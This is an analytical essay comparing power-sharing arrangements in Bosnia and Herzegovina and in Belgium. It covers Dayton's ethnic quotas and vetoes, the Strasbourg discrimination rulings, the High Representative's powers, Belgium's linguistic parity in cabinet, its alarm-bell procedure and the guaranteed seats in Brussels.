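Bosnia and Herzegovina gives three peoples equal power at the top of the state, although the largest is more than three times the size of the smallest. The rules come from the country's constitution, which is an annex to the peace agreement the parties initialled at Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995. The agreement ended a war that began in 1992 and killed about 100,000 people. A foreign official, the High Representative, oversees the settlement and can impose laws and dismiss politicians when the groups block each other.

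### The Dayton constitution

The constitution names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and classes all remaining citizens as "Others". Most Bosniaks are Muslim, most Croats are Catholic and most Serbs are Orthodox. The constitution also divides the country into two entities, each with its own government and parliament. Republika Srpska is mainly Serb, and the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina is mainly Bosniak and Croat. A small district, Brčko, belongs to both.

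According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), the international mediators had left ethnic privileges out of their basic principles. They accepted the privileges reluctantly and late, because some of the warring parties insisted. The mediators knew that the privileges probably conflicted with human rights law, so they added a clause giving the European Convention on Human Rights "priority over all other law". They hoped this would allow the privileges to be phased out.

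The presidency has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member, who take turns as chair. Voters in the Federation elect the Bosniak and the Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect the Serb. The members try to agree, but two of them can outvote the third. The outvoted member can then declare the decision destructive of a vital interest. A Serb member's objection goes to Republika Srpska's assembly, and a Bosniak or Croat member's objection goes to the delegates from the same group in the Federation's upper house. The decision does not take effect if two-thirds of the assembly or the delegates support the objection within ten days.

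Parliament has two chambers with equal powers. The House of Representatives has 42 members, 28 from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska, and people of any group can stand for it. The House of Peoples has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Republika Srpska's assembly chooses the Serbs, and the Bosniak and Croat delegates in the Federation's upper house choose the Bosniaks and Croats.

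### Where a bill can fail

Bosnia needs a new law on its High Judicial and Prosecutorial Council, which appoints and disciplines judges and prosecutors, before it can start accession talks with the European Union, which most parties say they want to join. The Office of the High Representative's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), sent to the United Nations in May, describes how ministers from the SNSD, the main Serb party, repeatedly kept the bill off the cabinet's agenda. The draft then went straight to the House of Peoples, while opposition members from Republika Srpska put a rival version before the House of Representatives. Parliament had passed neither by April 2026.

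If the bill did reach a vote in the House of Representatives, it would need more than a simple majority. If all 28 members from the Federation and 4 of the 14 from Republika Srpska voted for it, the result would be 32 to 10, but the majority would lack a third of the votes from Republika Srpska. The chair and two deputy chairs, one from each people, would then have three days to agree unanimously. If they could not, the bill would be defeated by what is called the entity veto, because the 10 opponents make up more than two-thirds of Republika Srpska's members. The Federation has the same veto but would need 19 of its 28 members to use it, so Croat parties cannot do so alone.

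The House of Peoples has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates, and it needs at least three from each people to meet. Any three delegates from the same people can therefore block a session by staying away, even if the other twelve attend.

Delegates who attend can still use the vital-interest veto. If three of a people's five delegates declare a bill destructive of their people's vital interest, it needs separate majorities among the Bosniak, Croat and Serb delegates. This extends the double majority to three groups, so a vote of twelve to three fails if the three are all from one people. If delegates from another people object to the veto, a small committee tries to settle the matter, and if it cannot, the Constitutional Court reviews it. The constitution does not define a vital interest, but in a 2004 case about higher education, the court examined the arguments for a veto, accepting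 one and rejecting another. Delegates who walk out do not have to give a reason that a court could examine, which is probably why parties now favour the quorum rule.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reviewed these rules in 2005. In an opinion quoted by the European Court of Human Rights, it argued that the main problem with vetoes is "not their use but their preventive effect", because politicians do not propose measures they expect others to block. The OHR reports that the cabinet likewise sends no bill to parliament without full political consensus. Counting vetoes therefore underestimates their influence. The Venice Commission considered the entity veto redundant and proposed abolishing the House of Peoples. It also proposed moving the vital-interest veto to the House of Representatives and limiting it mainly to language, education and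 culture.

### Equal thirds and unequal numbers

For a group with a third of the seats and a share p of the population, the formula for relative vote weight simplifies to (1 − p)/(2p). The table shows the results for the House of Peoples, using the last census before the war and the only one since.

| Group | Population, 1991 | Weight, 1991 | Population, 2013 | Weight, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
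| Bosniaks | 43.5% | 0.65 | 50.1% | 0.50 |
| Serbs | 31.2% | 1.1 | 30.8% | 1.1 |
| Croats | 17.4% | 2.4 | 15.4% | 2.7 |
| Others | 7.9% | 0 | 3.7% | 0 |

The 1991 figure for Others includes people who called themselves Yugoslavs, and the 2013 figure includes people who gave no answer. Republika Srpska rejected the 2013 results, arguing that the statistical agency had counted people who no longer lived in the country. Even with these problems, the figures clearly show that a Bosniak seat in the House of Peoples represented far more people than a Croat seat in 2013, about 350,000 compared with about 110,000.

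Bosnia's shares were out of proportion to its population from the start, whereas Lebanon's imbalance grew as its population changed. Bosnia's equal thirds reflected the three peoples' standing as equal parties to a peace, each of which had fielded an army. This may make the shares easier to defend when the population changes, since nobody ever justified them by population. Bosniaks already had a strong argument against equal thirds in 1995, and the 2013 census made it only somewhat stronger.

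The war did far more to change where people lived. Armies and militias drove people from their homes to create territories dominated by one people, and many never returned. This creates a problem for a constitution that allocates seats by territory, because using postwar population figures rewards the expulsions, while using prewar figures counts people where they no longer live.

### The dispute over the Federation's upper house

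The Federation is divided into ten cantons, whose assemblies elect the Federation's own House of Peoples. From 2002, this chamber had 17 Bosniaks, 17 Croats, 17 Serbs and 7 Others. The rules distributed each people's seats among the cantons according to the prewar census of 1991, which was to be used until refugees had returned. They also gave each people at least one seat in every canton, so the canton around Goražde had a Croat delegate, although the 2013 census found only a couple of dozen Croats there.

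This also affects the state parliament, because the Croat delegates in this chamber choose the five Croats in the state House of Peoples. Most Croats now live in Herzegovina and a few other areas, where the HDZ, the main Croat party, is strong. Croat delegates from mainly Bosniak cantons often belong to multi-ethnic parties that depend on Bosniak voters, so a larger number of these delegates weakens the HDZ's control over the Croat veto.

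Božo Ljubić, a Croat politician, challenged the rules before the Constitutional Court. In December 2016, the court struck down the guarantee of one seat per people in every canton, reasoning that the chamber must represent each people as fully as possible. Parliament failed to pass a replacement, so the court deleted the provisions in 2017. Croat parties took the ruling as support for their claim that Croats should choose Croat representatives. Their opponents read it as a decision about one chamber only.

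Christian Schmidt, then High Representative, imposed new rules on 2 October 2022, just after polls closed in a general election. He enlarged the chamber to 80 seats, 23 for each people and 11 for Others, and distributed them among the cantons using the 2013 census. He also raised the number of delegates needed to nominate the Federation's president and vice-presidents, and set deadlines to prevent deadlock. His supporters hoped the changes would allow the Federation to form governments again. Many Bosniak and multi-ethnic parties objected that he had changed the rules after people voted, and that the HDZ gained most. Both arguments have merit. The old figures counted people who had left, but using the 2013 census made the results of wartime expulsion a permanent basis for dividing power.

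### Who elects the Croat member of the presidency

Each voter in the Federation casts one vote for the presidency and can give it to a Bosniak or a Croat candidate, whatever the voter's own group. The Bosniak with the most votes wins one seat and the Croat with the most votes wins the other. Both groups vote on this common roll, and in 2013 Bosniaks made up about 70 per cent of the Federation's population and Croats about 22 per cent. At equal turnout, just under a third of Bosniaks can outvote all the Croats by voting together for a different Croat candidate.

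Željko Komšić has won the Croat seat four times. His first victory, in 2006, owed much to a split in the Croat vote between the HDZ's candidate and Ljubić, who led a breakaway party at the time. In 2018, he beat the HDZ's leader, Dragan Čović, by about 225,000 votes to 155,000, and in 2022 he beat the HDZ's Borjana Krišto by about 227,000 to 180,000. He did very poorly in the mainly Croat towns of western Herzegovina and well in mainly Bosniak towns, so most of his votes almost certainly came from Bosniaks.

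Croat parties argue that a seat reserved for Croats loses its purpose if another people chooses who sits in it. Croatia's government agrees, and its delegate complained to the Security Council in October 2025 that "electoral engineering" deprives Croats of a legitimate representative, according to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *10028th Meeting (AM)*. The HDZ wants an election law under which Croat votes decide the seat. This would have much the same effect as the sect-only voting that some Lebanese Christian parties want.

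Komšić's defenders reply that the constitution requires the member to be a Croat, but not to win the votes of Croats. Komšić declares himself a Croat, and he campaigned as a representative of all citizens. Ballots are secret, so nobody knows exactly how many Croats voted for him. His defenders also argue that a Croat-only electorate would deepen ethnic divisions, and that the HDZ has had plenty of power without the seat. Krišto, for example, became head of the state cabinet after losing to Komšić.

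Komšić's defenders are right about the law, but Croat parties did lose some power. Only the outvoted member of the presidency can start the vital-interest procedure there, so the HDZ could not start it while Komšić held the Croat seat, even though Croat delegates sympathetic to the party would have had the final say.

The HDZ won back the Croat seat in October 2026 without any change to this system. Komšić could not stand for a third consecutive term. Dnevnik.ba's *Bećirović i Cvijanović "obranili" pozicije, Filipović nova članica Predsjedništva BiH* (2026) reported that, with 94 per cent of votes counted, the HDZ's Darijana Filipović had 107,242 votes, about 37,000 more than the runner-up. Krišto had lost four years earlier with far more votes. The closer race for the Bosniak seat may have kept Bosniaks from voting for the Croat seat instead. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bosna Hersek'te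 Becirovic, Filipovic ve Cvijanovic seçim zaferini ilan etti*, Denis Bećirović led Bakir Izetbegović by about 38 per cent to 34, with a third candidate on 26. If so, the outcome of a reserved seat can depend on how close the larger group's own race is.

### The Strasbourg judgments

Others can vote in every election and sit in the House of Representatives, but they cannot serve in the presidency or the House of Peoples. The territorial rules also bar Serbs living in the Federation, and Bosniaks and Croats living in Republika Srpska, from standing for the presidency. On the 2013 figures, about 130,000 people were outside the three peoples, and about 258,000 belonged to one of them but were excluded by where they lived. Together, these two groups made up 11 per cent of the population.

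Candidates declare their own group, so some Others could stand for office by declaring themselves Bosniak, Croat or Serb. That is a lot to ask of a Roma or Jewish citizen, and the Venice Commission objected that it forces people to identify artificially with one of the three peoples.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In December 2009, the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, found that Bosnia had discriminated against them in the rules for both the House of Peoples and the presidency. The judges accepted that the rules had served to end a brutal war. They also said that Bosnia could keep some form of power-sharing without a total ban on candidates from other groups. The judges left the choice of a new system to Bosnia.

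Azra Zornić described herself only as a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina. In July 2014, the court found the same discrimination in her case, extending its reasoning from members of minorities to people who refuse to declare a group. It also said the time had come for a system in which every citizen could stand for office regardless of ethnicity.

Ilijaz Pilav is a Bosniak from Srebrenica, in Republika Srpska, where only a Serb can stand for the presidency. He won his challenge to this rule in June 2016. The ruling showed that a fixed share can exclude members of the groups it protects, although the court did not forbid all links between seats and territory.

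Slaven Kovačević, an adviser to Komšić, complained as a voter rather than a candidate. He lived in the Federation and could not vote for the Serb member of the presidency or for anyone representing Others. In August 2023, a Chamber ruled by six votes to one that this was discrimination. If the judgment had stood, Bosnia would have had to rethink who can vote for whom, as well as who can stand. But the Grand Chamber declared the application inadmissible in June 2025 because Kovačević did not qualify as a victim of the rules he was challenging. Its decision did not affect the earlier judgments on candidates.

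On 3 February 2026, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Zlatan Begić, a member of the House of Representatives who belongs to no constituent people. The constitution reserves that chamber's chair and two deputy chairs for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Two members nominated Begić in December 2022, but the chamber did not vote on him. The government argued that he had lost little because the posts had limited powers. Begić pointed out that their holders negotiate when a bill lacks enough votes from one entity. The Court found no objective and reasonable justification for excluding him. It awarded him no money for the discrimination, holding that the finding itself was sufficient. The judgment became final in May, but the constitution still reserves the posts.

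Seventeen years after the first judgment, Bosnia has not changed any of the rules at issue, and the clause that the mediators added in 1995 has not overridden them. The Constitutional Court held in 2006, and again in March 2024, that the Convention takes its authority in Bosnia from the constitution and therefore cannot override it. In 2018, the court acknowledged that the Strasbourg judgments require an amendment, but said that only parliament could make one.

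A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the House of Representatives and must also pass the House of Peoples, where any of the three peoples can block it. In April 2006, a package to strengthen the central institutions fell two votes short in the House of Representatives. Since then, the main obstacle has been disagreement over what should replace the present rules. If anyone could stand for the Federation's two seats in the presidency, Bosniak voters could fill both, so the HDZ wants a guarantee for Croats first. Bosniak and multi-ethnic parties regard such a guarantee as continuing the same discrimination. Serb parties have less at stake, since Serb voters would control Republika Srpska's seat even if anyone could stand for it, and they have little reason to help the others agree.

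Bosnia has also faced little penalty for delay. The Council of Europe supervises compliance but cannot rewrite a national constitution. The European Union at first required progress before its association agreement could take effect, but brought the agreement into force in 2015 even though the constitution had not been amended. In October 2025, the cabinet decided to form a twelve-member working group on the judgments. The OHR reports that no concrete proposal had emerged by the following April.

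### Peace and blocked institutions

Bosnia has not returned to war since 1995. The equal shares helped keep the peace, at least by getting the parties to sign the agreement, but other things probably mattered more in the early years. NATO sent about 60,000 troops. A much smaller force succeeded them, and an EU-led force took over in 2004. The war had also left the three peoples largely separated, with each side running its own territory. In a May 2026 report, the High Representative described security as "stable but fragile" and said that disputes remained confined to politics.

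The same report describes a state that can barely legislate. Between mid-October 2025 and mid-April 2026, the House of Peoples completed two sessions. Ten others never started or broke down because SNSD delegates walked out, sometimes with HDZ delegates. The House of Representatives held ten sessions in that period, but the bills it had recently passed were still waiting in the House of Peoples. Parliament has adopted the state budget on time only five times in the past 25 years, most recently for 2017. State institutions have relied on temporary financing for much of the time since then, while the two entities' budgets have grown.

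The SNSD used some of the walkouts to prevent votes on removing its ministers from office and one of its members from the leadership of the House of Peoples. A rule meant to stop majorities from harming Serbs thus also protects individual Serb politicians from losing their jobs.

Schmidt blamed the politicians for this. He wrote that the system could work "well enough if there were the will to make it work". The Venice Commission had put more of the blame on the rules, which it said combined to make effective government "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The Commission's argument is better, because leaders who want a weak central state have a good reason to block it, and the constitution lets three delegates do so with almost no consequences. Croat and Bosniak parties that want a working state cannot get one by winning more votes, because the SNSD can still block it with only its own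 few delegates.

The election of 4 October 2026 changed little. Preliminary results put Filipović in the presidency beside Bećirović and the SNSD's Željka Cvijanović, who both kept their seats (Karabegović, 2026, *Predsjedništvo BiH dobija novi sastav, prvi put dvije žene*). The SNSD won convincingly in Republika Srpska, according to a BBC report republished by Oslobođenje (*Izbori u Bosni i Hercegovini*, 2026). Komšić, who had argued for a state of citizens rather than peoples, failed to win a seat in the state parliament.

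### The High Representative

The High Representative has done much of what the institutions could not. The Dayton agreement is overseen by the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations whose Steering Board chooses the High Representative. At a meeting in Bonn in 1997, the council endorsed the High Representative's power to impose laws and remove officials. Successive High Representatives used these "Bonn powers" hundreds of times. They imposed a flag and a citizenship law, and in June 2004 Paddy Ashdown dismissed or suspended about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in one day. In 2023, Schmidt changed the Federation's constitution for a day so that a government could take office.

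Bosnia's outside guarantor therefore both deterred anyone from breaking the settlement and made decisions that the vetoes had blocked. The Venice Commission thought in 2005 that the system had "more or less functioned" because of the High Representative, and that this could not last. The arrangement also weakened the incentive to compromise, since leaders could refuse a deal, leave the decision to a foreign official and then denounce it. Voters could not remove that official.

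The main challenge has come from Milorad Dodik, the SNSD's leader, who signed laws rejecting the High Representative's authority as president of Republika Srpska. In February 2025, the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The ruling became final that summer and ended his presidency. Republika Srpska's assembly annulled several of the disputed laws in October 2025, and the SNSD's candidate narrowly won the election to replace him. The guarantor could still punish open defiance, but Dodik kept control of his party, and by spring 2026 he was again promoting union with Serbia.

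The guarantor's own position then became uncertain. Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, and the Steering Board could not agree on a successor in June, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). Rathfelder's *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt* (2026) reported that France, Germany and Britain had rejected the American favourite and that Washington had threatened consequences. On 30 June, neither an Italian nor a French candidate won enough support. The Steering Board instead made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative with the full powers of the office. Another attempt to agree on a successor failed on 14 July, according to Federalna's *PIC bez dogovora o novom visokom predstavniku, Crishock ostaje na čelu OHR-a* (2026).

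The United States, which brokered the Dayton agreement, now speaks openly of ending the role of High Representative. Its representative told the Security Council on 30 October that success for a High Representative includes working towards ending the job (Dnevnik.ba, *Američka predstavnica u UN-u*, 2026). But closing the office would remove the person who can override the vetoes while leaving the vetoes in place.

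Crishock was still acting High Representative on 2 December, when he urged the parties to form governments quickly. Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026) reported that Republika Srpska's assembly had by then demanded the departure of the foreign judges, who hold three of the nine seats on the Constitutional Court. The assembly has also refused to fill its vacant seats on the court. Crishock replied that the constitution provides for the foreign judges, and that anyone who wants them to leave must ask parliament to amend it.

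## Belgium and Brussels: equal numbers of ministers for two language groups

Belgium has given its Dutch and French speakers equal numbers of federal ministers since 1970, with very little violence and no foreign official to enforce the rule. *Federal techniques for protecting the rights of linguistic minorities* (Veny and Warnez, 2014) cites a European survey that found 56 per cent of the population were Dutch speakers and 38 per cent were French speakers. Most Dutch speakers live in Flanders, in the north, and most French speakers live in Wallonia, in the south, or in Brussels. The capital lies inside Flanders but is mainly French-speaking. Dutch speakers have guaranteed places in the Brussels government because they are a small minority in the city, though they are the majority nationally.

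### The federal rules

The House of Representatives has no fixed shares. Article 63 of the constitution, translated in Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, gives each electoral district seats in proportion to its inhabitants and requires seats to be redistributed every ten years. The redistribution before the 2024 election moved one seat from Wallonia to Brussels. Flanders now elects 87 of the 150 members, Wallonia 47 and Brussels 16.

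For certain decisions, Article 43 divides the members into a Dutch and a French language group. Members from Flanders join the Dutch group and members from Wallonia the French one, including any from the small German-speaking area in the east. Members from Brussels join the group of the language in which they first take their oath. Voters therefore do not have to declare what language they speak.

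Article 99 limits the cabinet to fifteen members and requires equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers, "with the possible exception of the prime minister". Bart De Wever, a Flemish nationalist who became prime minister in February 2025, formed a cabinet with seven ministers from each side and himself as the fifteenth member. French-speaking parties hold 33 of his coalition's 80 seats in the House, but half of the cabinet posts other than his. If French speakers are 40 per cent of the population, each one's weight relative to a Dutch speaker is about 1 in the House and 1.5 in the cabinet.

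Dutch speakers receive some compensation. Reuchamps (2005), in *La parité linguistique au sein du conseil des ministres*, points out that the prime minister has usually been a Dutch speaker and that more secretaries of state have come from the Dutch-speaking side. Secretaries of state are junior ministers outside the cabinet, and Article 104 exempts them from the requirement of equal numbers.

Article 99 does not require the ministers to have the support of most House members from their own language group. An ordinary federal government needs only a majority in the whole House. Charles Michel's government of 2014 had seven French-speaking ministers, including Michel himself, all from the liberal party MR, which held only 20 of the French group's 63 seats. The previous government, under Elio Di Rupo, lacked a majority in the Dutch group, where its parties held 43 of the 88 seats.

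Article 4 requires a special majority for some laws. A majority of each language group must be present, a majority of the votes in each group must be in favour, and the votes in favour must make up at least two-thirds of all votes cast. Suppose that all 150 members vote, 90 in the Dutch group and 60 in the French group. If every Dutch-speaking member and 25 French-speaking members support a bill, it has 115 votes, more than the 100 it needs overall, but it fails because it is six votes short of a majority in the French group.

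Parliament needs this majority to change the borders of the language areas or the powers of the regions, among other things. It has passed special-majority laws in each major state reform since 1980. Most other laws, including budgets, need only an ordinary majority.

Amending the constitution itself does not require a majority in each language group. Article 195 requires an election and then two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. In a House divided 90 to 60, all the Dutch-speaking members and ten French-speaking ones would be enough to pass a repeal of Article 99 in that chamber. French-speaking members can block a repeal there on their own only while Dutch speakers hold fewer than two-thirds of the seats, which are allocated by population.

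The Senate gives French speakers firmer protection, because Article 67 fixes its membership at 35 Dutch speakers, 24 French speakers and one German speaker. Dutch-speaking senators would be five votes short of two-thirds however much the Flemish population grew. De Wever's coalition set out to abolish the Senate, which would leave the equal cabinet dependent on the House alone. Abolition would matter little in practice while Dutch speakers are a little under 60 per cent of the population, but a great deal if they approached two-thirds.

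### The alarm bell and its two uses

The fourth rule is the alarm-bell procedure in Article 54. If three-quarters of a language group's members sign a motion stating that a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities, parliament must suspend the bill. The cabinet then has thirty days to give an opinion, after which the House votes on the opinion or on the bill, with any amendments. A group can use the procedure only once per bill, and cannot use it against a budget or a special-majority law.

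Formally, the alarm bell only delays a bill, because an ordinary majority can still pass it at the end. Its strength comes from the cabinet, where French speakers hold half of the ministries, leaving aside the prime minister. Belgian cabinets decide by consensus, so the Dutch-speaking ministers cannot simply outvote them. Cornet (2008) describes the procedure mainly as a deterrent, because a cabinet that cannot agree may have to resign and call an early election. A language group that uses the alarm bell is in effect threatening to bring down a government that usually includes its own parties.

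French-speaking members first used the language alarm bell in 1985, against a bill on university education in the Flemish province of Limburg. The second use came on 29 April 2010, according to the blog post *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010), in a dispute over the Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde electoral district. No other uses are known.

The district combined Brussels with the Dutch-speaking suburbs around it, where many French speakers had settled. These French speakers could vote for French-speaking parties from Brussels even though they lived in Flanders. Flemish parties wanted to split the district at the language border. On 7 November 2007, the Flemish members of a House committee outvoted the French-speaking members on this.

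French-speaking politicians used a milder procedure than the alarm bell, which Cornet thinks they avoided because they risked losing the government and the parliament. Under the milder procedure, one parliament can suspend another's bill for up to 120 days by declaring, with a three-quarters majority, that the bill seriously harms its interests. The parliament of the French Community, which runs French-language education and culture, used it first. Its suspension ended on 8 May 2008, and the assembly of French speakers in Brussels began another the next day. The Walloon and German-speaking parliaments later did the same, and the bill remained suspended for most of two and a half years.

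The government had already resigned over the same dispute when French speakers used the alarm bell. Parliament dissolved a few days later and the bill lapsed. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the procedure would work with a functioning cabinet, but the long effort to avoid using it supports Cornet's view that both sides feared the consequences.

The settlement came after the next election. According to a report of the House of Representatives (Chambre des représentants), eight parties that together had two-thirds of the seats and a majority in each language group agreed to it. Behrendt (2012, *Réflexions rétrospectives sur le sort d’une circonscription bientôt scindée*) dates the agreement to 11 October 2011. Parliament split the district in 2012, but residents of six suburbs with many French speakers kept the right to vote for candidates in Brussels. French speakers also received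 money for Brussels, and Flemish parties gained more powers for the regions and communities.

Belgium has another alarm bell, for religious and philosophical minorities in the community parliaments. In December 2025 the federal cabinet approved draft laws to abolish it, according to SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Abrogation de la procédure de sonnette d’alarme dans les parlements des Communautés* (2025). The government argued that politics and society had changed since 1971 and that other legal protections were enough. Conflict between Catholics and secular Belgians was once as important in politics as language, and as it faded, the procedure lost its defenders. The government did not propose abolishing the alarm bell for language groups.

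### The language census and the 1970 exchange

Dutch speakers have outnumbered French speakers since Belgium's first national census in 1846, when, according to Reuchamps, 57 per cent of people spoke Dutch or its dialects and 42 per cent spoke French or Walloon. But French was the language of government, the courts, the army and the universities in both Flanders and Wallonia. Between 1918 and 1940, 157 of the 246 ministers Reuchamps counted were French speakers.

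Before the war, a rule requiring equal numbers of ministers would have given Dutch speakers a clearly larger share of the cabinet. Cabinets moved towards equality in the 1950s, as a generation educated in Dutch reached senior positions. By 1970, French speakers could expect to become the minority in cabinet if nothing changed, so the same rule now guaranteed them a minimum share.

Brussels was the one place where French was still spreading. The city had been mainly Dutch-speaking, but after it became the capital, French spread through it and then into the surrounding villages. A census every ten years recorded which languages people spoke, and the results determined each municipality's official language. Under a law of 1932, a municipality had to provide services in both languages once 30 per cent of its people spoke the other language, and it changed its official language if the majority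 changed.

A census that asks people which language they speak resembles a vote. French had more prestige, and Flemish politicians complained that Dutch speakers around Brussels were declaring themselves French speakers. The 1947 results were so contentious that the government did not publish them until 1954, when three more municipalities joined the bilingual area of Brussels. Many Flemish mayors refused to cooperate with the next census, and in 1961 parliament removed the language questions. Belgium still counts its inhabitants and uses the results to move seats between districts, whereas Lebanon has avoided a census altogether.

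Parliament then fixed the border between the languages with laws of November 1962 and August 1963, and it has not moved since. According to *Kingdom of Belgium*, a study from the Forum of Federations, Dutch speakers demanded this because each census had moved the border north. So Dutch speakers, the national majority, also wanted a fixed arrangement in the one area where their numbers were falling.

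That disadvantaged French speakers in the Flemish suburbs. Some municipalities must deal with them in French if asked, but these residents vote for the Flemish Parliament, and public authorities in Flanders work in Dutch. Veny and Warnez note that the French Community may not subsidise a French-speaking cultural association in Flanders. A Flemish rule requires 75 per cent of a municipal library's collection to be in Dutch, even where most residents speak another language. Belgium has not ratified the European convention on national minorities, because the two sides cannot agree on who counts as a minority.

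In the constitutional exchange of 1970, Flemish politicians wanted autonomy in cultural matters and needed French-speaking votes to reach a two-thirds majority. According to Reuchamps, French-speaking politicians obtained three protections in return: the equal cabinet, special majorities and the alarm bell. Dutch speakers then received nearly the same protections in Brussels. The House completed the vote on equal numbers of ministers on 18 December 1970, six months after the Senate.

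This exchange gives each side a reason to respect the other's share. If Flemish parties objected to the equal cabinet because French speakers are only 40 per cent of the country, French-speaking parties could make the same argument against the guaranteed share of Dutch speakers in Brussels, who are a far smaller part of the city. Lebanon and Bosnia have no comparable pair of guarantees, because none of their groups is both a majority in the whole country and a protected minority in its capital. Flemish parties would have less reason to respect the arrangement if they stopped caring about Brussels, but that seems unlikely soon, since the Flemish Parliament sits there and Flanders claims the city as its capital.

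### The guarantees in Brussels

The Brussels parliament has 89 seats, of which 72 belong to French-language lists and 17 to Dutch-language lists. This division dates from the 2004 election. Before that, seats were divided between the language groups according to votes, and Dutch-language lists won 10 or 11 of 75. Because the Dutch-language group was so small, the far-right Flemish party Vlaams Blok had a realistic chance of winning a majority of it and then blocking any government. A reform in 2001 enlarged the parliament and fixed the Dutch-speaking share, partly to make this harder.

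The executive has a French-speaking minister-president, two French-speaking ministers and two Dutch-speaking ministers, according to the Brussels-Capital Region's *The Government of the Region*. One of the three secretaries of state is Dutch-speaking. To take office, the government needs a majority in each language group of the parliament, unlike federal governments.

Belgium no longer holds a language census, so nobody knows how many residents of Brussels speak Dutch. Surveys suggest that fewer than one household in ten speaks only Dutch at home. In June 2024, Dutch-language lists in Brussels won roughly 80,000 votes and French-language lists roughly 390,000, so the Dutch-language share was about 17 per cent. The table uses this vote share for Dutch speakers in Brussels and 40 per cent for French speakers nationally.

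| Institution | Smaller group | Group's size | Group's share of posts | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | French speakers | 40% | about 40% | about 1 |
| Federal ministers, without the prime minister | French speakers | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Brussels parliament | Dutch-list voters | 17% | 19% | 1.2 |
| Brussels ministers, without the minister-president | Dutch-list voters | 17% | 50% | 4.9 |

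Dutch-list voters are only slightly over-represented in parliament. A Dutch-language seat took about 4,700 votes on average and a French-language seat about 5,400. MR won more than 100,000 votes, according to ALDE Party's *615 days later* (2026), and received 20 seats, or about one for every 5,000 votes. Dutch-list voters are much more over-represented among ministers, although their weight falls to just over 3 times that of French-list voters if the minister-president counts as a French speaker.

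The advantage is greater for small parties than the averages show. A party needs 5 per cent of the votes within its own language group to win seats by itself. In 2024, this was about 4,000 votes on the Dutch-language side and nearly 20,000 on the French-language side. A small movement with both Dutch- and French-speaking supporters therefore has a strong reason to run a Dutch-language list.

Some have done so. In 2019 Agora, a group that wanted citizens chosen by lottery to make policy, entered parliament on the Dutch-language side with about 3,600 votes. In 2024 a new party, Team Fouad Ahidar, won three seats there with about 13,000 votes. Its founder had been a Flemish socialist, and the party appealed mainly to Muslim voters, many of whom do not speak Dutch at home. On the French-language side, 13,000 votes would have been a little over 3 per cent of the vote and could have won no seats.

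Voters can also choose either language group. They pick a language on the voting computer before it displays any lists, and nobody checks which language they speak. A French speaker who chooses a Dutch-language list has no say over the French-language seats, but votes in a contest with less than a quarter as many voters. If 8,000 people switched from French-language to Dutch-language lists, they would go from being 2 per cent of the first electorate to about 9 per cent of the second. The 17 Dutch-language seats can therefore depend partly on French-speaking voters, much as Željko Komšić's seat in Bosnia's presidency depended on Bosniaks.

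A cruder version of this problem arose in 1971, when Brussels elected an earlier metropolitan council whose executive was split equally between the language groups. A French-speaking party put Dutch-speaking candidates on its own list and won some of the Dutch-speaking posts. Flemish politicians called them "false Flemings". The present system requires each list to belong to one language group, and candidates cannot switch groups from one election to the next. This stops a French-speaking party from filling Dutch-speaking seats directly, but voters can still choose a list from either group.

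That freedom has advantages. Nobody has to register as a Dutch speaker or a French speaker, and people from bilingual families can change their minds at every election. It also gives some access to people whose first language is Arabic, Turkish or English, although they must still choose one of the two official languages to stand. Unlike Bosnia's Others, whom the constitution bars from the highest offices, they can reach the highest offices in Brussels. But the same freedom weakens the link between the reserved seats and the minority for whom parliament reserved them.

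### Long waits for a government

After its election on 13 June 2010, Belgium had no new government for 541 days, until 6 December 2011. According to Belga News Agency's *Brussels equals government formation record amid protests against continuing deadlock*, Belgium still holds the official world record, which only sovereign states can hold. The Flemish nationalist party N-VA came first in Flanders and the French-speaking socialist party PS came first in Wallonia. They disagreed about the Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde district, the financing of the regions and how many powers to take from the federal state.

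Special-majority laws lengthened these talks, because the state reform required them and the parties wanted to settle it before they governed together. Six parties could form a cabinet, but the reform needed eight. The rule requiring equal numbers of ministers contributed less directly, by obliging every government to include both language groups. Nearly all Belgian parties now compete in only one language group, because the old national parties split between 1968 and 1978. The negotiators therefore answer to separate electorates, so a Flemish leader rarely loses votes by offending Walloons.

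The next long delay followed the election of May 2019. Alexander De Croo's government took office 494 days later, on 1 October 2020, and a temporary government with emergency powers managed the first months of the pandemic. The Brussels Times' *The Brussels dice have been cast, but questions remain* describes the period as a struggle between coalitions with and without N-VA, in which PS eventually got its way. N-VA was again the largest party in Flanders, so leaving it out meant governing without a majority in the Dutch group. Federal law permits that, and the two sides were mostly arguing about parties and policy, so this delay is hard to attribute to the language rules.

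The Brussels formation after the election of 9 June 2024 took longer than either, with a coalition agreement only after 613 days. According to Belga News Agency's *Brussels parties reach coalition agreement 613 days after elections*, the seven parties planned to balance the budget by 2029. The Brussels Times' *Brussels ministers elected by new Parliament* (2026) reported that parliament elected Boris Dilliès of MR as minister-president, along with four ministers, on 14 February 2026. Forty-one French-speaking and nine Dutch-speaking members had signed their list.

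The coalition had nine of the 17 members of the Dutch-speaking group, the smallest possible majority: four Greens, two socialists, two liberals from Anders (formerly Open VLD) and one Christian Democrat from CD&V. If any of these four parties had left, the coalition would have lost its majority in the group. The single CD&V member therefore had the same power to prevent a government as the 20 members from MR.

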